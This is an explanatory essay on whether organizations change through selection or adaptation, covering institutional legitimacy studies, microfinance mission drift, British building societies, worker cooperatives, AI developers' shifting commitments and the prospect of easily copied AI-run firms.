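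Luck can also hide a small disadvantage. Suppose a town has fifty bakeries that give bread away and fifty that don't, and the growth of individual bakeries varies, for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year. If giving bread away slows growth by one percentage point a year, the bakeries that do it would still grow faster than the others in about two years out of five. After ten years, they would have gained market share in about one such town in five. Anyone who studied only one of the towns where they gained share could easily conclude that giving bread away helps a bakery grow.

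## Do organizations survive by being efficient or by being accepted?

The Japanese banks that kept insolvent firms open were protecting their own accounts. Outsiders also support organizations for looking the way people think they should. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many schools, hospitals and large companies last because they have the departments, job titles and procedures people expect, whether or not these improve the work.

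Formal structure is an organization's official plan of offices, rules and goals. Weber's followers thought such plans spread because, as work grows more complicated, organizations with a clear plan coordinate it better and outcompete the rest. John Meyer and Brian Rowan objected that this explanation assumes organizations follow their plans. Researchers who watched organizations at work kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. If the plan often has little to do with the work, so many organizations must have one for another reason.

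Meyer and Rowan argued that people come to see certain structures as the proper way to do things and stop asking for evidence that they work. They called such beliefs *myths*, though a myth in this sense can be true. A company without a safety department looks negligent to insurers and courts, even if it has few accidents. Even if nobody reads a company's economic forecasts, they reassure investors, and if a plan fails, the managers can use them to show that they took the usual care. Accepted structures also make it easier to start an organization, because a founder can put one together from familiar parts.

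Organizations that conform gain *legitimacy*, meaning acceptance as proper by the state, the professions, funders or the public. Legitimacy brings loans, grants and staff, and Meyer and Rowan concluded that it improves an organization's chances of survival regardless of how efficient it is. They thought that Lockheed, which built aircraft for the American military, and the Penn Central railway had both survived financial collapse by becoming partly components of the state. Penn Central is a doubtful example, because Conrail, a new government-backed company, had taken over its trains the year before their paper appeared.

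### Keeping the plan away from the work

The structures that make an organization accepted can be expensive, and they often contradict one another. A university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and better students, but it gets less teaching for its money. In American schools, everyone from the federal government to the individual teacher may claim to decide the curriculum. A manager who tried to enforce every part of the official plan would mostly create a public record of failure.

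Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations avoid this by *decoupling*, or keeping the official structure while letting the actual work depart from it. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. A hospital records how many patients it treats and pays less attention to how many it cures. The staff sort out practical problems among themselves. Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraudulent, because people who trust one another may work hard to get the job done well. They took no position on whether decoupling benefits or harms society.

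In 2001 James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied a case of decoupling. In the 1980s and early 1990s, many large American companies announced plans to buy back their own shares, which investors liked, but some did not follow through. Companies were more likely not to follow through if their top executives had more power over the board, or if they had ties to other companies that had also not followed through.

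Decoupling limits how much selection changes the way organizations work. If funders abandon organizations without safety departments, safety departments will become common, but people may work no more safely than before. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but differ a good deal in practice.

Meyer and Rowan thought survival depended on acceptance more in some industries than in others. Customers can inspect a car, and a court can rule that it is defective, so a car maker has to build it well. It is much harder to show that a school has produced a defective graduate. An industry can also change over time. In Meyer and Rowan's account, American schools once gave fairly specific training and had to meet strict standards of efficiency, but later offered vaguer services that people judged by certificates.

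### Three pressures to be alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations are so similar. Weber had thought that competition made them so. DiMaggio and Powell believed that the state and the professions had taken over that role, and that managers who tried to change their organizations for good reasons ended up making them more alike. They called this growing resemblance *institutional isomorphism*. Competition produces a different kind of resemblance, as when every bakery buys the same oven because it is the cheapest to run.

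DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures:

- *Coercive* pressure comes from the law, from public expectations, or from organizations that control something others need. A state may require its cities to hire officials by examination, for example.
- *Mimetic* pressure is the pull to copy others when managers are unsure what to do. Some of the large companies that split themselves into divisions after their rivals had done so were probably responding to it.
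- *Normative* pressure comes from the professions. Finance directors who took similar degrees, and who meet through the same associations, bring similar ideas of a proper finance department to every company that hires them.

Pressures to conform often overlap. If a hospital appoints an accountant because its lender insists, and the accountant sets up the system that accountants everywhere use, the hospital is under both coercive pressure from the lender and normative pressure from the accounting profession. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) separates three kinds of copying that researchers have measured. A firm may copy what many others do, what large or successful firms do, or what seems to have worked. Only the last requires evidence that the practice is useful, and that evidence may be poor.

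### Conforming or closing

Organizations can come to resemble one another because they conform or because those that do not conform close. Suppose 40 of a town's 100 bakeries have a food-safety certificate. The share rises to 60 per cent if 20 of the others apply for one. It also rises to 60 per cent if nobody applies but 33 of the others go out of business, since 40 of the remaining 67 then have certificates. (It would also do so if 50 new bakeries all opened with one, as Meyer and Rowan's remark about founders suggests.)

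When a bakery applies for a certificate, it is adapting, and its owners' wish for acceptance helps explain why. If bakeries without certificates close, that is selection, whatever reasons the others had for getting theirs. DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures mostly describe how organizations come to conform. Testing Meyer and Rowan's claim that acceptance improves survival requires studying which organizations close.

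In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published the best-known evidence of conforming. They studied how civil service rules, which award government jobs by merit instead of political favour, spread among American cities from 1880 to 1935. The rules spread quickly where the state required them and gradually elsewhere. Until about 1915, a city's characteristics, such as its size and the proportion of immigrants in its population, helped predict whether it would adopt the rules, but after that they no longer did. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were solving their own problems, while later ones adopted the rules because people had come to expect them of any proper city.

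Cities hardly ever close, so selection through closure can't explain how civil service rules spread among them. Tolbert and Zucker's argument about motives is weaker. They found that cities' characteristics predicted early adoption better than later adoption, and concluded that later cities adopted the rules because the rules had become accepted. But if the cities with the greatest need adopted first, the remaining cities would have been more alike, and their characteristics would have predicted adoption less well even if every city was still acting on its needs. Tolbert and Zucker also inferred the growing acceptance of the rules from the pattern of adoption, without measuring it.

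In 1997 Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell published a study of the adoption and consequences of *total quality management*, a popular programme for involving all staff in finding and fixing defects, at more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters adapted the programme to their circumstances and became more efficient. Late adopters tended to use the standard version and gained legitimacy instead. The findings fit the civil service study well, and both studies concern existing organizations that changed. But the hospitals chose when to start, so some of the early adopters may already have been better run.

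Organizations also drop structures when outsiders stop approving of them. Meyer and Rowan gave equal opportunity programmes as an example of what makes people trust a company's hiring. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against diversity programmes that his administration considered illegal, including those of private companies. Three days later the retailer Target said it was ending its diversity goals. The order can't fully explain such cuts, because Walmart and Meta had already cut back their programmes after the political and legal climate changed. These programmes became less common without any company having to close.

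### Acceptance and survival in Toronto

The main evidence on closing comes from a study of 389 voluntary social service organizations in Toronto founded between 1970 and 1980. In *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, Singh, Tucker and House (1986) asked whether young organizations die more often because their staff are still learning to work together or because outsiders do not yet accept them. They measured acceptance by whether each organization was listed in the city's directory of community services, whether it had a charitable registration number from the tax authorities, and how large its board was at the start.

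Organizations that gained this kind of acceptance were less likely to die, while most internal changes made no difference. Singh and colleagues therefore found more support for the explanation based on acceptance. This is selection, but the approved organizations were not necessarily better at helping people.

Joel Baum and Christine Oliver (1991) studied Toronto's nurseries and day-care centres from 1971 to 1987. Some had contracts with the city, which paid for the care of children from poorer families. Others shared a site with a school, a church or a community centre. Centres with such ties were less likely to close, and the advantage grew as competition intensified. Townsend (2008) cites this result and the earlier Toronto study as evidence that such ties help organizations survive. Townsend adds that the ties matter most for new organizations, particularly if the technology or the kind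 of organization is also new.

These ties bring more than approval, however. A city contract supplies paying customers, and a centre in a church hall may pay little rent. This is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's view that acceptance works partly by bringing in resources. But a contract to supply the city's schools would also make a bakery less likely to close, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of legitimacy. A directory entry is a better test of whether acceptance itself helps, though it too may bring in clients.

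A second difficulty is that the city and the tax authorities choose whom to approve. If they turn away badly run organizations, those with approval will last longer even if the approval does nothing for them. To separate these effects, a researcher would need approvals that were nearly random, such as those from a waiting list that closes on an arbitrary date. Without that, the Toronto studies make it likely that acceptance helps, but leave it uncertain how much. *Organizational Legitimacy*, a 2016 review by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, still cited the 1986 study as evidence that legitimacy affects survival.

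Acceptance may also protect a whole kind of organization. *Better Together* (Lander and Heugens, 2017) combined studies of how the number of organizations in a population affects founding and failure. When a kind of organization had political and public approval, growing numbers encouraged more foundings, and failure was less of a problem. Ecologists had mostly inferred approval from the rising numbers, so treating it as a separate variable is useful.

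### How strong are the pressures?

Heugens and Lander pooled 234 results from 51 studies to estimate the strength of the three pressures. The average correlation between pressure and resemblance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no connection, was 0.07 for coercive pressure, 0.09 for mimetic and 0.10 for normative.

These correlations are small. Suppose half of a large group of firms are under pressure to adopt a policy, and half of the whole group adopt it. With a correlation of 0.10, 55 per cent of the firms under pressure would have adopted it, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Each pressure accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how closely organizations resemble one another. Heugens and Lander (2009) also call the influence of social structure weak in their later published article, *Structure! agency! (and other quarrels)*.

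The earlier version has two more results that fit the theory poorly. Coercive pressure correlated at 0.16 with organizations adopting the same policies but at only 0.02 with their adopting the same structures, although Meyer and Rowan had set out to explain structure. The pressures also predicted resemblance less well in education and health care than in most other industries, although schools and hospitals were Meyer and Rowan's favourite examples. Nearly all schools may already conform, which would leave little variation to predict, but comparing schools with one another can't test that.

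Study design also affected the results. Studies that looked at organizations at one point in time found stronger effects than those that followed them for years. Heugens and Lander suggest that organizations may grow more alike in some periods and less alike in others. More recent studies also reported stronger effects, perhaps because journals had become less willing to publish results that went against an established theory.

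Conforming was more strongly correlated with success, at 0.23 on average. In the same example, that would mean 62 per cent of conforming firms did well, compared with 38 per cent of the others. For *symbolic* benefits, such as reputation and public endorsement, the correlation was 0.18 and fairly steady across studies. For *substantive* benefits, such as efficiency or financial performance, it was 0.24, but it varied so much that in some settings the true correlation is probably negative. In the published article, Heugens and Lander conclude that conforming improves both kinds of performance. The studies they combined mostly measured how organizations performed, not which of them closed, and the correlations could also arise because successful organizations find it easier to meet others' expectations.

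### Is acceptance just another name for success?

One objection is that institutional sociologists measure legitimacy by its supposed effects. If we call an organization legitimate because funders support it, we can't explain that support by the organization's legitimacy. The Toronto researchers largely avoided this problem by using public records that did not depend on whether an organization later closed.

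In a 1996 study of commercial banks in the Minneapolis and St Paul area, David Deephouse measured acceptance by how regulators treated each bank and how newspapers wrote about it. Banks with strategies more like those of other banks had more approval from both, even after he accounted for their age, size and performance.

Meyer and Rowan had proposed a more direct test. Researchers could show bankers loan applications that were identical except that some included econometric forecasts, and see whether the bankers offered those applicants more money. Meyer and Rowan also suggested checking whether a research department helps a company more where people expect companies to have one. If the department were useful only for its research, those expectations should make no difference.

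Another objection is that conforming may be efficient. Boxenbaum explains in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that rationalized myths begin as solutions to problems that many organizations recognize. Meyer and Rowan themselves said that a particularly effective practice can become a rule that others have to follow. A firm may copy its neighbours' bookkeeping only to look respectable and still end up with better accounts.

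In 2000 Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein separated the two effects in a study of 100 of the largest American industrial companies. They searched published reports for links between each company and fashionable techniques such as quality programmes, teams and giving staff more say. Companies with such links were no more profitable than the rest, but people admired them more and thought them better managed, and their chief executives earned more. Fashion brought these companies acceptance without efficiency, but the study covered only very large firms. Heugens and Lander found a substantive benefit on average, which suggests that this result isn't the rule.

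Although critics have complained that institutional theory leaves organizations nothing to do but obey, Meyer and Rowan had already described powerful organizations that help write the rules. Car makers, for example, try to influence the legal standards for a satisfactory car, which their rivals then have to meet. Survivors may therefore owe some of their fitness to standards they helped set. However, *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* warns that organizations that insist too strongly on their legitimacy may seem manipulative and lose the approval they wanted.

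An organization that conforms in everything also faces direct competition from all the others that do the same. Deephouse studied the Minneapolis and St Paul banks again in 1999 and found that those moderately different from the average performed better than those that were very similar to the others or very different from them.

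## Can an organization keep a mission that costs it money?

Giving bread away costs a bakery money that its rivals can spend on ovens. Suppose a town has 100 bakeries of equal size, and 50 of them give bread to people who cannot pay. The givers' share of the trade could fall to 40 per cent if ten owners stop giving, or if ten sell to a company whose shareholders want a profit and the new managers stop. It could also fall to 40 per cent if all 50 keep giving but the other 50 grow by half, because the total trade would then equal that of 125 bakeries of the original size.

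Strictly speaking, selection occurs only when organizations grow or close at different rates. An owner who stops giving has changed the bakery's aims, which is adaptation. Selling the bakery or converting it to another legal form is also adaptation if the bakery counts as the same organization afterwards, though some ecologists would say it doesn't. The distinction matters in practice because a rule against selling bakeries doesn't stop a rival from growing.

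Researchers call it *mission drift* when an organization moves away from its founding purpose towards whatever keeps it funded. Competition may cause drift, but drift happens inside organizations that survive.

### Small loans

Microfinance lenders make small loans, usually without collateral, to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Most began as charities funded by donations, and many have become commercial since the early 1990s. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, saw this as mission drift and called it "a terrible wrong turn" in a 2011 article quoted by Cull (2015).

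Fixed costs give lenders a reason to drift from their mission. If arranging and collecting a loan costs $50 whatever its size, the lender needs 33 per cent interest to cover that cost on a $150 loan but only about 4 per cent on a $1,200 loan. Poorer people tend to take smaller loans, so researchers use a lender's average loan size as a rough measure of how poor its clients are.

Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007), in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Village banks, which lend through large groups whose members answer for one another's debts, made loans averaging about $150. They lent mostly to women, who were 88 per cent of their clients, and lost 8 per cent of their assets a year. Lenders that lent to individuals made loans averaging about $1,220, had 46 per cent women clients, and earned 1 per cent of their assets a year. But among the individual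 lenders, those that covered their costs tended to make smaller loans and lend to more women, so profit and mission can be compatible.

Among lenders that make individual loans, the larger and older ones reached fewer poor people, which is what mission drift would produce. But Cull and colleagues observed each lender only once, so they could not see whether any had changed. Older lenders may have started out with better-off clients. Successful clients also take larger loans as their businesses grow, so larger loans don't necessarily mean that a lender has abandoned its poorer clients.

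Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, followed 379 lenders in 74 countries, typically for four years each, between 1998 and 2008. The average loan did not rise, although income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the period. The lenders also did not move towards cities or individual loans. Lenders that made more profit per client made larger loans, but so did lenders with higher costs per client, and cost had the stronger effect. This suggests that a lender can serve poor people and still make money if it keeps its costs down, and that badly run lenders are the most likely to drift away from poor clients.

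The sample consists of lenders that paid for a credit rating, mainly to attract outside money, so it may not represent other lenders. A steady average loan size could also hide drift if some lenders move to richer clients while new ones start serving the poor.

Converting to another legal form seems to make more difference. D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, studied 66 charities that became companies with shareholders. Their average loan rose from $566 before conversion to $1,368 afterward, with a jump in the year of conversion and the next year. Clients gained in other ways, as interest rates fell by about six percentage points and the average number of savers rose from about 8,000 to 53,000. D'Espallier and colleagues attribute about four points of the fall in interest rates to the conversion itself.

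The loan figures compare the same lenders before and after, without estimating what their loans would have been otherwise. Roy Mersland, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the larger loans could be a sign of drift. But better-funded lenders might also be giving the same clients the amounts they had already needed. According to CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?*, lenders keep a client's first few loans small to test whether the client repays. The average loan can therefore rise just because more clients have passed the test.

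*Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions* (Sherpa, Olarewaju and Egbe, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 2,102 lenders in 114 countries between 2002 and 2016. Lenders that took a commercial approach had more borrowers and larger loans, but their financial performance was no better. In a study of Nepal, Sherpa (2025) found that lenders that converted became less profitable at first and more profitable later.

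If commercial lenders are not more profitable, their growth probably comes from easier access to money. A charity has no owners to put in capital, and in most countries it may not take deposits. D'Espallier and colleagues list access to money among the main motives for converting, and also mention competition from newcomers and ordinary banks. These are reasons for managers to convert, so the studies are mostly evidence about adaptation.

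There is less evidence on selection in the strict sense. In one example, from Bolivia, the lenders that left were the ones without the mission. According to *Banking on Competition* (2025), commercial lenders entered Bolivian microfinance and took on borrowers who had started with specialist lenders, then withdrew after Brazil's financial crisis of 1999 led to widespread defaults.

### Building societies

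A British building society is a lender owned by its savers and borrowers, and most of its loans are mortgages. It pays no dividends, so it can put any surplus into its reserves or into better rates for members. A 1986 law allowed a society to become a bank with shareholders if its members voted for it. Between 1989 and 2000, ten societies floated on the stock market or sold themselves to a bank.

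| Society | How it stopped being mutual | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | floated, 1989 | Santander bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | sold to Lloyds, 1995 | part of Lloyds |
| National & Provincial | sold to Abbey National, 1996 | part of Abbey National |
| Alliance & Leicester | floated, 1997 | Santander bought it in 2008 |
| Halifax | floated, 1997 | merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001; Lloyds took over the merged bank in 2009 |
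| Woolwich | floated, 1997 | Barclays bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | sold to Bank of Ireland, 1997 | part of Bank of Ireland |
| Northern Rock | floated, 1997 | the government nationalized it in 2008 |
| Birmingham Midshires | sold to Halifax, 1999 | part of Halifax |
| Bradford & Bingley | floated, 2000 | the government nationalized it in 2008 |

Managers said that conversion would give them capital and freedom to expand. Members had a simpler reason to vote for it, which was free shares or cash, often worth more than £1,000. That money came from reserves that earlier members had built up over a century or more. Some people opened accounts in several societies in the hope of a payment. Members of Nationwide, the largest society left, narrowly voted against converting in 1998.

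Most of the large mutual societies gave up the mutual form in about ten years because their members voted to convert. Selection had little to do with it, since customers were not leaving the societies for better-run banks.

The later outcomes look more like selection, and they favored staying mutual. None of the six building societies that floated is still an independent bank, while Nationwide is still independent and mutual. In 2024 it bought Virgin Money, which had earlier bought the healthy part of Northern Rock, one of the six.

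This comparison makes the mutuals look better than they are, however. A company with shareholders can lose its independence without failing if somebody offers a good price, as Barclays did for Woolwich. A building society is much harder to buy. Mutuals also got into trouble in the financial crisis. Dunfermline collapsed in 2009, and Nationwide took over much of its business, having already rescued the Derbyshire and Cheshire societies. Britain had more than 100 building societies in 1990 and has little more than 40 now, mainly because small ones have merged into larger ones.

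### Worker cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, the workers control the firm and have one vote each. Economists have suggested several reasons why such firms should fail. If members own the firm collectively, they lose their claim on it when they leave, so a baker two years from retirement will prefer higher pay now to an oven that takes ten years to pay for itself. Banks may hesitate to lend to a firm whose members can vote to raise their own pay. Skilled workers may leave for firms with less equal wages.

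In 1984 the economist Avner Ben-Ner argued that even successful cooperatives would tend to disappear. Suppose a cooperative bakery's ten members earn £30,000 each and an ordinary employee would cost £22,000. When a member retires, the other nine can hire an employee and share the £8,000 difference, or nearly £900 each. If they do this every time, the bakery will end up as a conventional firm with one owner. Economists call this *degeneration*. It is a form of adaptation and can happen without any pressure from rivals.

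Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, used social security data on 29,125 Uruguayan firms that opened between 1997 and 2009, of which 223 were worker-managed. By the end of the period, 40.4 per cent of the worker-managed firms had closed, against 53 per cent of the conventional ones. The raw comparison is biased towards worker-managed firms, because the law requires them to start with at least six members and the smallest firms close most often. But worker-managed firms still had a 29 per cent lower yearly risk of closure after Burdín excluded firms with fewer than six workers and controlled for size, starting wages, industry, founding year and payroll tax.

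If degeneration were common, some of these survivors might be cooperatives only in name. Burdín therefore repeated the analysis without the cooperatives whose hired employees averaged more than 20 per cent of the number of members, and the result hardly changed.

Members may also keep a poor business going because it is their job, like the owners with low exit thresholds in the study by Gimeno and colleagues. If so, cooperatives should have had their biggest advantage when other work was scarce, but their advantage was slightly larger in the boom of 2004 to 2007 than in the crisis of 1999 to 2002. Steadier employment seemed to explain about a third of the advantage. Burdín found the advantage only in services, with no reliable difference in manufacturing or transport. Cooperatives may also attract especially committed workers, which would help them survive regardless of who controlled the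 firm.

An organization can survive without doing well. Dean (2024), in *Worker takeovers*, studied failed Uruguayan firms that their workers reopened as cooperatives. These cooperatives lasted longer than other firms but paid less. Between 2013 and 2015 a state fund lent $70 million to 20 worker-managed firms, 18 of them takeovers of this kind. By 2018 only four had closed, but the fund had lost $65 million.

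Cooperatives made up only about 1 per cent of the firms in Burdín's data, which is puzzling if they close less often than other firms. Burdín suggests looking at how hard it is to found a cooperative and to expand one. Among surviving firms, conventional ones added jobs faster, though perhaps partly because they started smaller. So selection may favour cooperatives through lower closure rates and conventional firms through faster growth.

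### AI developers

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies were founded to make the technology safe, and caution costs them money when their rivals are less careful. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that intended to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it said it would need billions of dollars for computing, and it set up a company that could take investors' money. The non-profit controlled the company, and investors' profits were capped.

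In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' returns. It said investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. The first version of the plan would have ended the non-profit's control. Former employees and other critics objected that the non-profit was the only body whose legal duty was to the mission. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. Under the structure adopted that October, the non-profit appoints the company's directors and owns about 26 per cent of it, and there is no longer a cap on profits. Critics say the non-profit's formal control means little because nearly the same people sit on both boards.

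Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, committed in 2023 to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

Critics see this as the failure of the mission, because a promise to stop matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, and this one failed under that pressure. They also accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic is right that one company's pause would not stop the others. But its conclusion also depends on the claim that AI will be safer if Anthropic stays among the leading developers. That claim is hard to check, and any developer could make it about itself.

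OpenAI and Anthropic both survived and grew while changing their policies, so their cases do not show selection among organizations. Showing selection would require studying many developers, more than a handful, and finding that some kept costly commitments and closed or lost ground as a result. The two cases do provide some evidence of adaptation to competition, because both companies cited the need to keep up with rivals, or the money required to do so, as a reason for the change. That evidence is imperfect, since blaming competition is more comfortable than admitting to a change of heart.

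### What protects a mission

An *asset lock* is a rule that prevents members or owners from sharing out an organization's wealth. The building societies had no such rule, so members could vote themselves the reserves. Nationwide introduced a partial lock in 1997 by making new members sign over any future conversion payment to charity, and no large society has floated since 2000. The collapse of several converted banks probably also discouraged conversions. In Uruguay, fewer than a tenth of worker-managed firms have individual shares, so members usually have no stake to sell, but they can still replace retired members with non-member employees.

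OpenAI's case shows another limit. Charity law obliged the non-profit to use its assets for its purpose, so it received a large holding in the new company. But the holding is valuable only if the company does well commercially. An asset lock like this can keep money in a charity's hands without making the business behind it any more cautious.

Dedicated donors can cover costs that customers don't. In *The Microfinance Business Model*, Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2017) examined 1,335 lenders and found that most needed subsidies. Only 36 per cent of borrowers were with lenders that would have made a profit if they had paid a normal rate for all their capital. They also cite a study in which lenders with steadier subsidies made smaller loans, which suggests that reliable donors help a lender keep serving poor clients.

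But subsidies do not always go to the organizations most committed to the mission. The commercial banks in their data received more subsidy per borrower than the charities, even though they made much larger loans. Donors may also give less than they pledged. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit had received only about $130 million when it turned to investors.

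Regulation can protect a mission by making it expensive to abandon. Uruguayan cooperatives are exempt from payroll tax on their members only if they have no more than one employee for every five members, apart from seasonal staff. Dean reports that only about half of the registered producer cooperatives are within the limit. The exemption may be too small to keep the rest within it, or some may never have meant to be run by their workers. British law requires building societies to raise at least half of their funds from members, so they could not finance most of their mortgages on the money markets, as Northern Rock did before it ran out of cash when those markets froze in 2007.

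Regulation can also work against a mission. Banking authorities usually want a lender that takes deposits to have owners, so a microfinance charity that wants to offer savings accounts generally has to convert into a company with owners. For AI developers, the most useful rule would also bind their rivals. Anthropic objected to pausing alone, and that objection would be much weaker if everyone had to pause.

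Customers will sometimes pay for a mission, especially when they are the people it serves. Charities that make tiny loans charged an average of 28 per cent a year after inflation, compared with 22 per cent at commercial microfinance banks, and people still borrowed from them. But among lenders in the 2007 study that made loans to individuals, profits rose with interest rates only up to about 60 per cent a year. Members of a cooperative may accept lower pay in return for a steadier job and a vote, and a building society's customers benefit from the money it does not pay out in dividends.

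Customers are less likely to pay for a mission that mainly helps other people. Companies may pay more for an AI system that makes fewer dangerous mistakes in their own work. But if a developer paused development, most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers.

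## What changes when an organization's staff can be copied?

A bakery that keeps its mission through years of competition is still only one bakery, and people are bad at copying organizations. An *AI-run organization*, in which AI systems make most operating and management decisions even if people own it, might be much easier to copy because most of its staff is software. If so, one of the main reasons to think that organizations hardly evolve would no longer apply.

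### Copying a business that people run

In *Replication as Strategy*, Winter and Szulanski (2001) looked at companies that open many similar outlets, as McDonald's does. By then such companies were active in over 60 industries. Winter and Szulanski argued that a company has to discover and refine its formula before it can open outlets in large numbers. Scholars had mostly treated these companies as repeating a simple formula.

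The *Arrow core* is the correct list of features worth copying, together with the kinds of place where those features work. As Foss explains in *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (2009), a company has to work from a *template* that only approximates this list. A baker may think that customers come for the sourdough when they come because the shop is next to a school. If the baker then opens forty sourdough shops, most will do worse than expected.

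Szulanski and Winter (2002) reported in *Getting It Right the Second Time* that nearly all attempts at replication fail. They advised managers to copy a working outlet exactly and to change things only once the copy is running. A manager who changes ten things at the start can't tell which of them caused a problem.

The parts of a business also depend on one another. *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (Rivkin, 2000) modelled strategies made of many interacting elements and found that small errors greatly reduce the performance of firms that try to copy a whole strategy. In the bakery example, a new bakery copies each of the twenty things the original does right correctly nine times out of ten. If each thing works independently, the copy gets 90 per cent of the benefit on average. If each works only when four others are also right, it gets 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. If each needs all the others,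 only the 12 per cent of copies with all twenty right get any benefit.

A firm can usually copy itself more accurately than its rivals can copy it. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, found that this advantage matters most for strategies of moderate complexity. Suppose the firm gets one element in a hundred wrong, its rivals get one in ten wrong, and a copy succeeds only if every element is right. With one element, both will usually succeed. With twenty, the firm succeeds 82 per cent of the time and its rivals 12 per cent. With five hundred, both almost always fail.

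Intel went further than most companies to make its factories alike. In Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009), its former chairman Craig Barrett said that Intel had about six large chip factories that nominally used the same technology, but each manager had chosen different equipment and recipes, so moving a product from one to another was "next to impossible". Barrett called in 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every factory would now be the same. When one asked whether they could vote, Barrett agreed but claimed 22 votes for himself. Intel then copied everything down to the paint and the floor tiles.

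Such detail mattered in chipmaking, where even the length of a hose that cools an electrode had once had a catastrophic effect. With an earlier generation of chips, a new factory had taken about a year to match the original's *yield*, the share of chips that work. Under Copy Exactly, new factories matched it from the start. Intel's *Manufacturing Capital*, from around the end of 2020, still described the company's processes as "transferred identically" to each factory. But copying at this level took audits, committees and a lot of central control, and Barrett admitted that it drove many of Intel's people nuts.

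### Patel's automated firm

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagined how this would change if every worker and manager were an AI system as capable as a person. The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu helped him with the essay.

A company that trains an excellent AI engineer pays for the training once, and each further copy costs only the computing power to run it. The copies keep the original's *tacit knowledge*, which is what people know how to do but cannot write down. A company can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand different projects. It can put copies of the chief executive in every management post, so managers no longer pursue their own aims. A central AI system can learn from what all the copies have seen.

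Patel accepts Gwern's view that human firms do not evolve because they cannot replicate, but concludes that automated firms would evolve, since new firms could copy whichever combination of staff works best. They would grow, improve and be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". *From Firms to Computation* (2025) similarly compares AI systems with employees. A company has a limited number of senior posts for good employees, but it can use a successful AI system in many places at once.

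Patel described the essay as casual speculation and was "25% sure" that it roughly described how such firms would work.

### What copies well in late 2026

People can already copy part of a company. Paperclip, a free program for running teams of AI agents, can save a company as a folder of text files. According to Paperclip's *Export & Import*, the folder holds the company's goal, its projects, each agent's role and instructions, and the "skills" the agents use. One command turns the folder into a new company. Paperclip also publishes ready-made companies, and eWeek's *Meet Paperclip* reported plans for a marketplace where people could download whole content agencies, trading desks and software shops.

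Anyone can rent the AI model an agent runs on or, if its developer has published it, download it. The agent's stored memories and software tools are also easy to copy. So an AI-run organization can copy its staff, but the copies know what the originals learned on the job only if it is stored in the copied files or the model.

A marketplace for templates would also help rivals, because anyone who has the files can copy the company as accurately as its owner can. Patel expects firms to differ mainly in their data and intellectual property once labour is easy to copy.

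Other parts of a business cannot be copied. Copying the files of a successful online shop produces a second shop with no customers, money or reputation. Paperclip removes passwords and other secrets when it exports a company, so the copy needs its own accounts. The startup Skyfall AI wanted its agents to run real businesses and had to buy three, as Stanciuc reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (2026). A human owner still approves the most important decisions.

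Companies also need people for legal reasons. The consultancy BCG noted in 2025 that no country recognized AI systems as legal persons, so they could not lead a company or sign binding documents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons. One person can direct many companies, so these rules slow copying less than the need to win trust does. BCG gives the example of a new automated insurer, which might struggle to persuade customers that it would pay their claims.

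Many organizations will probably have both human and AI staff. Schönfeldt suggests in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that most organizations don't replicate regularly because training people and passing on a structure cost too much. If AI agents carried over the structure and most of the knowledge, a new organization would have to train people only for the remaining jobs, though the human part would still copy as badly as before. This analysis is preliminary, but an organization with mixed staff seems more likely in the near term than Patel's firm without any people.

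Patel also assumed that copies would work together with almost no misunderstandings. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) consider current AI models fairly poor at coordinating. They cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

### How fast could a trait spread?

Suppose that organizations with some trait leave 3 per cent more copies in each generation than those without it. The ratio of organizations with the trait to those without it then grows by a factor of 1.03 per generation. To go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, which is a factor of 99². The number of generations is

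$$n = \frac{2\ln 99}{\ln 1.03} \approx 311$$

Yudkowsky's figure of 768 generations for the same advantage was for a gene that starts as a single copy in a population of 100,000.

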